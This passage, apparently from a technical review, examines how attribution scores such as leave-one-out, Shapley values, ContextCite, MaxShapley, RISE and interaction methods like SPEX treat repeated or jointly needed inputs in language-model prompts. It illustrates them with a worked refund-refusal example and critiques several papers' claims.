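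These problems also affect how researchers evaluate models. On the 46 questions with a strict copy on another page, counting only the gold page as correct made four search systems look 13 to 24 percentage points worse at finding the evidence with their top result. In MMDocRAG, giving credit for citing a copy reversed 11 per cent of the pairwise rankings among the 65 stronger systems, although the best system stayed the same. Some benchmarks also use masking to decide which regions count as evidence. One of them, DocAttriBench, kept 78 of 115 questions without copies and 11 of 30 with them. Yuan and colleagues had no access to its filtering records, so they report this as an association. If the filter caused this difference, the benchmark contains too few of the questions on which the removal test is least reliable.

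### Finding the copies automatically

Set-level masking requires a list of copies, which benchmarks and ordinary prompts do not provide. Yuan and colleagues built a detector that finds them. A model that can read images is given the region under test, the question, and the answer, and it writes one sentence stating the fact the region supplies, along with the key words or numbers. The system collects other passages from pages that contain those words or rank highly in a search for the fact. The same model checks whether each passage establishes the fact alone. The system then masks the original region and every passage that passed the check.

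The detector missed too many of the copies in a long document. Measured against the original annotations, its recall (the share of pages with copies that it found) was 0.47, below the target of at least 0.70. Its precision (the share of flagged pages that contained a copy) was 0.50. A reviewer then examined the 28 flagged pages that were not in the annotations and found strict copies on 10 of them. Counting these raises precision to 0.68 and recall to 0.55, still below its target.

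The detector did better in the masking experiment, where only copies on the six pages matter. For Qwen2.5-VL, it found a copy for 21 of the 29 questions. Across the three models in this comparison, masking the detected set lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86 per cent to 32–38 per cent. Masking every annotated instance, also in whole blocks of text, lowered it to 20–24 per cent, so masking the detected set achieved about 78 per cent of that reduction for each model. The intervals for these estimates are again wide, with lower ends around 50 per cent. Hiding a similar amount of unrelated text had almost no effect, so the models probably did not fail simply because they had less to read.

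A cruder method masks every block that contains one of the key words or numbers, without checking what the block states. This can mask unrelated blocks, because a number such as 41 per cent can occur many times in a report with different meanings. Fewer answers survived this method (8 to 21 per cent), but it hid three times as much of the page. Only 27 per cent of the additional blocks it masked were real copies, compared with 61 per cent for the detector. It also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5 per cent of the controls, compared with 3.3 per cent for the detector.

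Even a perfect detector of this type would find only copies. In the variant of the refund example where the late order is also a sale item, a search for other statements of the 30-day rule would find the policy page but miss the sale-item rule. The model would still refuse the refund with both A and B removed, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the 30-day rule played no part in the refusal.

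## How do scores that divide credit treat repeated inputs?

The removal test gives A and B no credit. Scores that divide credit average a unit's effect over many versions of the prompt, including versions without the other copy. In the refund example, they give both statements of the 30-day rule some credit. But the amount each gets depends on how many times the prompt states the rule, even when repeating it doesn't change the decision.

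### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known of these scores in 1953, as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a prompt, the procedure is to put the units in a random order, add them to the background one at a time, and record how much v changes when each unit arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply it to retrieved documents with the usual formula,

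φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of units and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i.

The three units of the refund example can be added to the prompt in 3! = 6 orders. The probability of refusal jumps from 0 to 1 when the prompt first contains C and at least one statement of the rule. In the four orders that start with A or B, the jump happens when C is added. In the order C, A, B it happens when A is added, and in C, B, A when B is added. So C has a Shapley value of 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B have 1/6 each.

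Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, list four properties that only this rule satisfies together. The values add up to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅). Units that always have the same effect get the same value, as A and B do here. A unit that never changes v gets zero. If v is the sum of two measures, each unit's value for v is the sum of its values for those measures. All four properties hold however much retrieved documents overlap. Nematov and colleagues write that the properties generally fail for retrieved documents because the documents' effects are not additive, but this misreads the last property, which is about adding measures rather than documents.

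The trouble is that the Shapley value can be the same for very different prompts. With only two units, the formula reduces to

φ_A = ½ [v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({A, B}) − v({B})].

The first bracket is the effect of A in the keep-only test, and the second is its effect in the removal test. The Shapley value is the average of the two effects, so it doesn't show which of the tests A passed.

| Two units, A and B | Keep-only effect of each | Removal effect of each | Shapley value of each |
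|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first row to prove that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy. In the paper, the two units are whole models with identical outputs, so either could replace the other, yet each gets a value of 1/2. From these values alone, an analyst cannot tell whether deleting one unit would reverse the decision or do nothing. Interaction scores can distinguish the rows because they keep the difference between the two tests, while the Shapley value averages the two.

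### What repetition does to the Shapley value

Suppose the prompt contains the order record C and k copies of the 30-day rule. C completes the refusal in every ordering except those where it comes first. Each of the k + 1 units is equally likely to come first, so C has a value of k/(k + 1). When C comes first, the copy that comes second completes the refusal. The copies therefore split the remaining 1/(k + 1) equally, which gives each a value of 1/(k(k + 1)).

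When the rule appears once, C and the rule each get 1/2 of the credit. When it appears twice, C gets 2/3 and each copy gets 1/6. When it appears five times, C gets 5/6 and each copy gets 1/30. In all three cases, the assistant refuses the refund but would grant it if every copy of the rule were removed.

Adding up the copies' scores recovers the credit for the fact only when the fact needs no partner, so the common description of this effect as "splitting" credit among copies can mislead. If C is in the background, the k copies share the whole effect, and their scores sum to 1. When C is under test, the copies' sum falls from 1/2 to 1/6 as their number rises from one to five, and C gains what they lose. Treating all the copies as a single unit restores scores of 1/2 for that unit and 1/2 for C, but the analyst must first know which units are copies.

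The shift can be defended because the Shapley value combines how much a unit can do with how easily other units could do it instead. C is harder to replace than any single statement of the rule, and the more copies there are, the less likely it is that losing a few at random would matter. But a reader who takes the value as a measure of how much the decision depended on the 30-day rule would conclude that repeating an instruction makes it less important. Ranking units by value makes this worse, since a unit that independently raises the probability of refusal by 0.05 would rank above each of five copies of the rule that decides the case.

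### ContextCite

Exact Shapley values require v for all 2ⁿ subsets, which is out of reach for a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, estimates scores from as few as 32 subsets. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and record the model's response to the full context.
2. Draw a random subset by keeping each source with probability one half, and delete the rest.
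3. Compute the probability that the model gives its original response to the shortened context.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds. A linear formula can produce any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for the chosen number of subsets, then fit a formula that predicts the log-odds as a constant plus one weight for each source present.

The scores are the weights, which are fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This means 32 subsets can be enough for 98 sentences if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues support that assumption by finding that two datasets usually have few "relevant" sources, defined as sources whose removal changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. Because this test removes one source at a time, the count would leave out both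 copies of a repeated fact.

"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" compares ContextCite with four other scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The alternatives were leave-one-out, gradients, similarity between the source and the response, and attention, the weights by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The first measure was how far the log-probability of the response fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sources. The second was how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives with only 32 subsets. By definition, no score can beat leave-one-out on the first measure when only one source is deleted, so ContextCite's advantage there must come from deleting several sources at once.

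How such a fit treats copies is easiest to work out for a yes-or-no outcome, without the log-odds or the LASSO penalty. Suppose C is in the background and the outcome is 1 if at least one of k copies of the rule is present, and 0 otherwise. Each copy is present in half of the subsets, independently of the others. With enough subsets, a copy's weight is then the average outcome when it is present minus the average outcome when it is absent. The first average is 1. The second is 1 − (1/2)^(k−1), because the outcome is 0 only if the other k − 1 copies are all missing too. So the weight is

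1 − [1 − (1/2)^(k−1)] = (1/2)^(k−1).

A single statement gets a weight of 1, each of two copies gets 1/2, and each of five gets 1/16. The weights of five copies add up to only 5/16, whereas their Shapley values would add up to 1. If the experimenter also tests C, each copy's weight halves to (1/2)^k, where k is the number of copies, and C gets 1 − (1/2)^k. In the original refund example, A and B each get 1/4 and C gets 3/4. Game theorists call these weights Banzhaf values. They differ from Shapley values because keeping each input with probability 1/2 mostly produces medium-sized subsets, which usually contain another copy.

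Both of ContextCite's refinements change this result. On the log-odds scale, the outcome depends on how the model combines copies. In the earlier additive model, the fit recovers a weight of 4 for each statement, so adding a copy does not lower the original's weight. If the rule instead adds 4 in total, however often the prompt states it, each of k copies gets a weight of 4 × (1/2)^(k−1). The large drop that Yuan and colleagues measured for copied facts looks more like the second case.

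In this idealised setting, the penalty lowers every positive weight by the same amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. A fact stated once would keep most of its weight, but the same fact stated five times could disappear from the explanation.

A small sample can also miss the rule's effect entirely. A random subset omits all five copies only once in 32 draws on average, so a sample of 32 subsets has a 36 per cent chance of including no such subset. The data would then contain no sign that the rule matters.

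### Shapley values for retrieved documents

Nematov and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for real prompts, which was possible because each prompt had ten documents and therefore only 1,024 subsets. They tested three models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two datasets. Their v is the log-probability of the response the model gave with all ten documents.

In one experiment directly relevant to redundancy, researchers used exhaustive search to find the pair of documents whose joint removal lowered v the most for each question. They then counted how many of those two documents were among each method's two highest scores. The results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, were as follows.

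| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| ContextCite, 100 subsets | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Averaging over subsets is clearly better than leave-one-out at finding documents that matter jointly, and 100 subsets were about as good as all 1,024. But even the exact values missed a fifth or more of the documents in the most damaging pairs. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents. They examined three kinds, with 20 prompts for each, using invented facts that no model could have learned in training. In the first kind, two documents gave the same answer. In the second, each gave half of the answer. In the third, one document was needed to make use of the other. Mistral answered each question twice, once with the two documents in each order.

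With near-duplicates, the document that came first consistently got the higher score, which Nematov and colleagues call position bias. Their printed example suggests that the higher score may instead reflect which document's wording the model copied. One document says that people in the invented town of Blimpton greet each other by "touching elbows", and the other describes an "elbow-touch greeting". The model's answer used the wording of whichever document came first. Since v measures the probability of those exact words, the document that contains them has an advantage even if both supply the same fact.

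Nematov and colleagues also conclude that v alone cannot distinguish duplicates from documents that each give half of the answer, because in both cases one document has a high v and the other a slightly lower one. This is true of the single-document values they describe, but also computing the value for the pair can separate the cases. A duplicate adds little to the first document, whereas the other half of the answer should add a lot. Their example of two halves is also a poor test. The question asks which two functions a magical loom performs, but the model replied only that it performs two functions, so the score is for a sentence that contains neither half of the answer.

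When the model needed one document to make use of the other, every method favoured the document containing the final answer, whatever the order. In the example, one document identifies a planet's most popular actor and the other gives that actor's name and salary. If the outcome were yes-or-no and required both documents, their Shapley values would be equal. Here the salary document contains most of the words in the response, so it raises the log-probability by itself. The other document scores lower because the methods measure the response's wording instead of whether the model could have answered correctly.

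### Paying the best source

Patel and colleagues want to divide credit for a different reason. When a search engine answers a question directly, fewer people visit the websites it drew on, and they want a fair basis for paying those sites. Their method, MaxShapley, does not rerun the search model on subsets of the sources. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. A set of sources I is then worth

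U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max over i in I of vᵢⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of point j and vᵢⱼ is the rating of source i on that point. In other words, the best available source determines how well the set supports each point, and a second source for the same point adds nothing unless it is better.

The Shapley values of this measure are easy to compute exactly, because each point requires only one sort of the ratings instead of 2ⁿ evaluations. Suppose one source supports a point at 0.9 and another at 0.6. Both cover the range from 0 to 0.6, so they split it and get 0.3 each. Only the first source covers the range from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gets another 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Two identical sources would split the credit equally.

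Suppose the explanation of the refund refusal has two equally weighted points, the 30-day rule and the age of the order. MaxShapley gives 1/2 to C, the order record, and 1/4 each to A and B, the two copies of the rule. With five copies, C still gets 1/2 and the copies share the other half, whereas Shapley values computed from the assistant's decisions move credit from the rule to the order record as the rule is repeated. However, MaxShapley describes the assistant less accurately, because its formula values C alone at 1/2 even though C alone never produces a refusal.

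MaxShapley also measures support rather than dependence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a response, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies sources that support it. MaxShapley's ratings are corroborative, so a source that states a key point gets credit even if the model ignored it.

To test MaxShapley, Patel and colleagues had two annotators mark the relevant sources for 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question. With GPT-4.1 nano on MuSiQUE, the overlap between the top-ranked and the marked sources was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxShapley used 5.4 per cent of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a common approximation that fits a weighted linear formula to sampled subsets, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. MaxShapley's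 rankings agreed strongly with those from exact Shapley values on two datasets and moderately on MS MARCO.

The exact values are an unsteady reference because a language model grades a new answer for every subset. In one case, two answers that people would consider equivalent got average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. The human labels also record relevance, so these results show that MaxShapley finds useful sources, but not whether it divides credit correctly among copies.

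When payments are divided equally among copies, a publisher can increase its share by posting duplicates. If two publishers support a point equally well, each gets half, but if one posts the same article on a second site, it gets two thirds. Patel and colleagues chose the best-source rule partly because it does not raise the total reward when near-duplicates appear, but the rule does not protect the other publisher's share. They also describe a variant that pays extra when several sources confirm a point, multiplying the reward by 1 + λ(t − 1) for t sources, with λ between 0 and 1. They warn that this variant would reward copies and rewrites as if they were independent confirmation, and suggest removing or grouping duplicates first. Grouping by owner would also prevent a publisher from gaining share through a second site.

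### Crediting only what is new

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, from February 2026, takes the opposite approach. Its score, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), credits a unit only for information about the output that the rest of the prompt does not already provide. The formal measure is conditional mutual information,

Δᵢ = I(cᵢ ; Y | all other units) = average of log [ p(Y | cᵢ, others) / p(Y | others) ],

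and RISE divides each Δᵢ by the sum over all units. If one estimates p(Y | others) by deleting cᵢ from the prompt, the quantity inside the average is the ordinary leave-one-out score.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* motivates the score with the example of a person looking for a café. A says to turn left, B repeats A's advice, and C says to take the second right. The person turns left. According to the paper, a good explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing, because B adds nothing to A. But A also adds nothing to B, and a corollary in the paper states that two exact copies both score zero. Since the paper gives C a score of about zero too, the explanation credits no one for the left turn.

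Another of its claimed results is that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of all the original units unchanged. This fails in the case of copying, which the score is meant to handle. In the refund example with only A and C, both units are necessary and have positive scores. Adding B, which is redundant, reduces A's score to zero.

Scoring units in sequence would give the right answer for the café example. A gets credit for what it adds to C, and B gets credit for what it adds to A and C, which is nothing. But reversing the order would give B the credit. *MCIR* (2026), an October paper on a similar score for general machine learning, acknowledges this limit. The score compares each feature with a chosen set of others, so the choice of sets determines which copy keeps a positive score. The method cannot identify the original.

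The scores also depend on how the inputs vary across prompts, because mutual information is calculated over many prompts. If the copies A and B are assumed to always appear or disappear together, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a RISE score of 0 and C gets 1. If an experimenter instead includes A, B and C independently, each in half of the prompts, A adds one bit of information in the quarter of prompts that contain C but not B. C adds one bit in the three quarters that contain A or B. The scores become 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C.

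The reported tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They added repeated, paraphrased or overlapping text and compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same. "Perturbation" in the table means removing units and measuring the change.

| Test and measure | Attention | Perturbation | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats and paraphrases: duplicate-split (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
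| Repeats and paraphrases: rank stability (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Overlapping passages: split index (lower is better) | 0.8445 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| Overlapping passages: faithfulness gap (higher is better) | −3.15 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

The paper concludes that RISE suppresses redundancy better than the alternatives. In the first test, however, attention has the lower duplicate-split score. RISE also has by far the least stable rankings, which the paper defends as a deliberate shift of credit away from copies. In the test with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out have identical results on both measures, including standard deviations. RISE probably reduces to leave-one-out in that test, as its formula would suggest, and leave-one-out has the same advantage over attention there.

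### Should copies share credit?

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether to discount redundant features depends on the analyst's goal. The table shows how much this choice affects the scores in the refund example. Each cell gives the score of C, then the score of each statement of the rule. The linear fit is the unpenalised one for a yes-or-no outcome.

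| Score | Rule stated once | Twice | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.17 | 0.83 and 0.03 |
| Linear fit | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.97 and 0.03 |
| MaxShapley | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.10 |
| Largest contribution | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The last row comes from *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020), which scores a unit by the largest amount it adds to any subset of the others. A adds 1 to a prompt that contains only C, so A scores 1 however many copies of it exist. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) lists three properties that no other score combines. A unit's score is at least what the unit adds to all the others, removing other units from the analysis never raises it, and no score that meets the first two conditions is lower.

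Full credit suits someone who wants to know which inputs could have produced the decision. If the shop extends its refund window to 60 days, its staff need to find every statement of the old rule, and this score marks them all. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) argues on scientific grounds that a duplicate should leave the importance of every other feature unchanged, because it provides no new information about how things are related. The Shapley value violates this requirement, since C's credit rises from 1/2 to 5/6 as copies are added.

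Five copies have a combined score of 5, which readers could mistake for five independent reasons. Units that are each enough and units that are needed together both score 1, so the score cannot distinguish them. Because the score is a maximum over many subsets, random error in any one measurement can inflate it.

Sharing credit among repeated inputs suits the division of a fixed sum, such as a payment to publishers or a reward in training. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses Shapley values to reward a language model for finding varied solutions to a problem. It values m identical solutions at log(1 + cm), where c is a positive constant. Each solution gets 1/m of that amount, whereas leave-one-out gives each only what the last one added. With c = 1 and four identical solutions, each gets 0.40 under Shapley values and 0.22 under leave-one-out.

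*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that cloned agents in a team should get equal credit, and rejects leave-one-out because it gives every clone zero. It also cites a case that it describes as free of redundancy, in which three agents have reference scores of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. Those numbers are consistent with a team in which the second agent alone achieves the full result of 14 and the first alone achieves 6. If so, the case does involve redundancy, and the first agent gets a leave-one-out score of zero because the second can achieve the full result without it.

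Giving copies no credit is useful for shortening a prompt, because a score of zero identifies a unit that can be removed. But only one such unit can safely be removed before the scores are recomputed. A and B both score zero, yet removing both would change the refusal to a refund. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable for pruning when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

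## Which experiments tell redundant inputs from inputs that are needed together?

Removing A and B together turns the refusal into a refund, but that result alone doesn't show that either statement of the rule would have been enough, because removing two units that are needed together would also change the decision. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to run the prompt with neither unit, with only the first, with only the second, and with both.

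### The four-condition test

Statisticians call this layout a two-by-two factorial design. The background stays the same in all four versions, and one number summarises the result, the interaction

I = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither).

| Two units | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
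| Each adds half | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second cancels first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The formula can also take the form

I = [v(both) − v(second)] − [v(first) − v(neither)],

where the first bracket is the first unit's effect in the removal test and the second is its effect in the keep-only test. The Shapley value averages these two effects and is 1/2 in each of the first three rows, whereas the interaction subtracts one from the other and so tells the rows apart.

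The last row is a reason to report the four values along with the interaction. Suppose the first unit is the 30-day rule and the second is a manager's note exempting this customer from it. With C in the background, the assistant refuses the refund only when it has the rule without the note. The interaction is −1, the same as for two copies of the rule, although the note prevents the refusal instead of duplicating a reason for it.

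The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. In the earlier example where the effects of the two statements add up in log-odds, the interaction is 0 on that scale. In probability, it is 0.998 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.12, or about −0.64.

### A and B with and without the order record

The interaction between A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when the order record, C, is in the prompt. Without C, the assistant grants the refund in all four versions, so the interaction is 0. An experimenter who left out the order record would conclude that A and B do not interact and do not affect the decision.

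Single-unit removal and keep-only tests miss the effects of A and B, even though the tests together cover all eight rows of the refund table. A has no effect in either test, because v({A, B, C}) − v({B, C}) and v({A}) − v(∅) are both 0. A's effect appears in v({A, C}) − v({C}) = 1, but neither test compares those two rows.

Every pair in the refund example has an interaction that depends on the third unit.

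| Pair | Third unit absent | Third unit present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A and C | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| B and C | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |

The interaction between A and C disappears once B is in the prompt, because C is then enough without A.

The averages in the last column are the usual way to give each pair a single score. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. To score a set of units S, one computes the interaction among the units in S with each possible set T of other units present, then takes a weighted sum of the results. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices differ only in their weights, and for three units both give the averages in the table.

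### Three or more copies

Deleting units from the full prompt two at a time reveals the redundancy between A and B in the refund example, but misses it if the prompt contains a third copy of the rule, D. Keep C in the background. When the experimenter tests A and B, D stays in place, so the assistant refuses in all four versions and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The same is true of A and D, and of B and D. The search therefore finds no redundancy, although deleting all three copies would reverse the decision.

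The table shows several interactions for k copies of the rule, with C in the background.

| Copies | Pair, at the full prompt | Pair, Shapley average | Pair, Banzhaf average | All k copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/4 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 | +1 |

The averages stay negative because they include prompts without the other copies, where the pair's interaction is −1. They move toward zero as the number of copies grows, because these prompts are a smaller share of the average.

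The last column extends the interaction to all k copies by adding and subtracting the values of all 2ᵏ versions. For three units, it is the value with all three, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single units, minus the value with none. The result is +1 both for three copies (1 − 3 + 3 − 0) and for three units that are all needed together (1 − 0 + 0 − 0). A negative interaction therefore indicates redundancy only for pairs and other even-sized groups.

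In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied which training images jointly influence an image classifier. Among training images of the same class as the test image, they treat the group with the most positive interaction as synergistic, meaning that its members achieve more together than separately. They treat the group with the most negative interaction as redundant. But under this rule, three interchangeable images would count as synergistic, even though each is enough for the correct classification. They describe the rule as a heuristic and report a case where redundant pictures of birds appeared as a synergistic pair because of interactions with other images.

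An experimenter who already suspects that a particular group of k copies is redundant can test it with k + 2 prompts instead of 2ᵏ. One prompt includes none of the copies, one includes all of them, and the rest include one copy each. If every copy produces the decision alone and the decision disappears when all are absent, each copy is sufficient and the group is redundant. For five copies, this takes 7 prompts instead of 32.

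### Cost and noise

The number of prompts grows quickly when there is no shortlist of units to test. A full test of k units has 2ᵏ conditions, which is 32 for five units and more than a million for twenty. Removing at most two units at a time takes fewer prompts, but 100 units still require 5,051: 1 full prompt, 100 with one unit missing, and 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 with two missing. This search would also miss any fact that the prompt states in three different units, because at least one copy would always remain.

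If the experimenter can see only the model's answers, each condition also needs repeated runs. With 100 runs per condition, each estimated rate has a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The interaction combines four such rates with independent errors, so its standard error is at most √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10. That is precise enough to distinguish −1 from +1, but an estimated interaction of −0.2 could be noise. Halving the standard error would take 400 runs per condition.

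Standard errors are smaller when the rates are close to 0 or 1. If each of the four rates is 0.05 or 0.95, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.04. Interactions among more units can have larger standard errors. An interaction among five units combines 32 rates, and its standard error can be 0.28.

A search over many pairs also produces false positives. If the standard error is 0.10 and none of the 4,950 pairs interacts, more than 200 will show an interaction beyond ±0.2 by chance. The search would take about 505,000 runs, and the experimenter would then have to retest the apparent interactions with new runs. Access to the model's probabilities removes the sampling error, but the search still needs thousands of prompts.

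### How sparse methods avoid testing every subset

Several recent methods assume that only a few interactions matter, even in a long prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) first rewrites v as a sum with one term for each possible set of units. The size of each term is its Fourier coefficient, and the term changes sign whenever the experimenter adds one of the set's units to the prompt or removes one. For a pair of units, the coefficient is one quarter of the four-condition interaction, averaged with equal weight over all versions of the rest of the prompt. With C in the background, the coefficient for A and B is −1/4.

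A prompt with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX looks for the few large ones in four steps:

1. It chooses 256 versions of the prompt according to a pattern that sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups. The model's outputs on these versions reveal the sum of the coefficients in each group. SPEX does this with three different patterns.
2. It repeats the measurements after switching a chosen set of units from kept to deleted or the reverse. This flips the sign of any coefficient whose units include an odd number of the switched ones.
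3. If a group contains only one large coefficient, its sequence of sign flips identifies the units involved. The switches follow an error-correcting code, of the kind that engineers use to send messages over noisy lines, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other groups. This can leave a single large coefficient in a group that previously had several, and the search continues.

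For n units, the number of model calls is approximately 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n, where the 5 is roughly the largest number of units in an interaction that the code can identify. With logarithms to base 2, this is about 25,500 calls for 100 units and 38,300 for 1,000. An exhaustive search for interactions of up to five units among 100 would have to cover about 79 million sets.

Kang and colleagues judged SPEX by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the variation in a model's output its explanation predicts when random units of the input are missing. They tested it on film reviews and two sets of reading questions, using small models of up to 3 billion parameters. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 per cent more faithful than methods that score each unit separately. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences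 that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

That example concerns sentences needed together. For redundancy, Kang and colleagues use an image of a dog playing with a basketball. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which they interpret as redundancy. They interpret another negative interaction differently. GPT-4o mini answered a harmless variant of the trolley problem incorrectly 92.1 per cent of the time, and SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". The score measured support for the correct answer, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the words jointly reminded the model of the original puzzle. Even a correctly measured negative score therefore needs interpretation.

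Butler and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a second regularity. In the film reviews and image captions they examined, when a set of inputs had a large interaction, its subsets usually did too. For example, if three words had a strong joint effect, so did most pairs of those words. For the strongest interactions, more than 80 per cent of the subsets with one fewer member were also among the strongest.

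ProxySPEX runs the model on random versions of the prompt, trains a set of small decision trees to predict its outputs, and computes the interactions from the trees without further model calls. It matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls, and about 200 coefficients were enough to describe the model's behaviour. Butler and colleagues tested budgets between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n calls for n units, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 units. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a linear fit like the one in ContextCite. It did less well on artificial data with five-way interactions whose subsets had no effect.

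Many copies of the same fact fit the second regularity but not the assumption that few interactions matter. For k copies with C in the background, every non-empty group of copies has a coefficient of −1/2ᵏ. Two copies give three coefficients of −1/4, but ten copies give 1,023 coefficients of about −0.001. As with ContextCite, random deletion rarely removes every copy when there are many. If a rule has five copies, about 166 of 5,300 random prompts would lack all of them, which is plenty, but if it has twelve, only one or two would. If other units have moderate effects, an explanation that leaves out the rule can still have high faithfulness, because most test prompts contain at least one copy.

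ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its trees, which may differ from those in the model. In May 2026, Thies and colleagues described ProxySHAP, which also trains trees but can correct for this difference. The model's output equals the trees' prediction plus an error, and interactions add in the same way, so the model's interactions equal the trees' interactions plus those of the error. ProxySHAP computes the trees' interactions exactly and estimates the error's interactions from the prompts it has already run.

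The correction helps when the input has few units, but it can hurt when there are many. For interactions of up to k units in an input of n units, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of prompts. Thies and colleagues recommend using it for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of prompts is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. With 100 units, that means many more than 100 prompts for pairs and many more than 10,000 for groups of three.

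Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and molecules, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, each input had about 60 to 72 units, and the methods were allowed between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than the other methods with the same amount of computation, and adding the correction made it about ten times slower without improving it. Many of the 54 datasets are tables, and the models studied on tables are often sets of decision trees, which could favour a tree-based method like ProxySHAP. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, but found the same advantage for other types of model.

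### Redundant, unique and synergistic effects

An interaction of zero can mean that two units act independently, or that they overlap in one respect and need each other in another. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, reports these parts separately. Let e₁ and e₂ be the effects of adding each unit alone, and let e₁₂ be the effect of adding both. If all three are positive, with e₁₂ the largest or equal to the largest, the parts are

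- redundant: R = min(e₁, e₂), the effect that either unit can achieve;
- unique: e₁ − R for the first unit and e₂ − R for the second;
- synergistic: S = e₁₂ − max(e₁, e₂), the effect that only the pair can achieve.

The four parts add up to e₁₂, and the interaction equals S − R. When either unit is enough on its own, R = 1 and S = 0, and when both are needed together, R = 0 and S = 1.

The split between redundancy (R) and synergy (S) depends on what the prompt contains before the experimenter changes it. Suppose C is in the background and the other statement of the rule is present with probability p. Switching one statement between present and absent then changes the probability of refusal by 1 − p, while switching both together can change it by 1. So R = 1 − p and S = p. If the prompt starts with neither statement, adding either one is enough, and the effect is entirely redundant. If it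 starts with both, only removing both has any effect, and the effect is entirely synergistic. This is why {A} and {B} can each be sufficient sets with C in the background while the only flip set is {A, B}.

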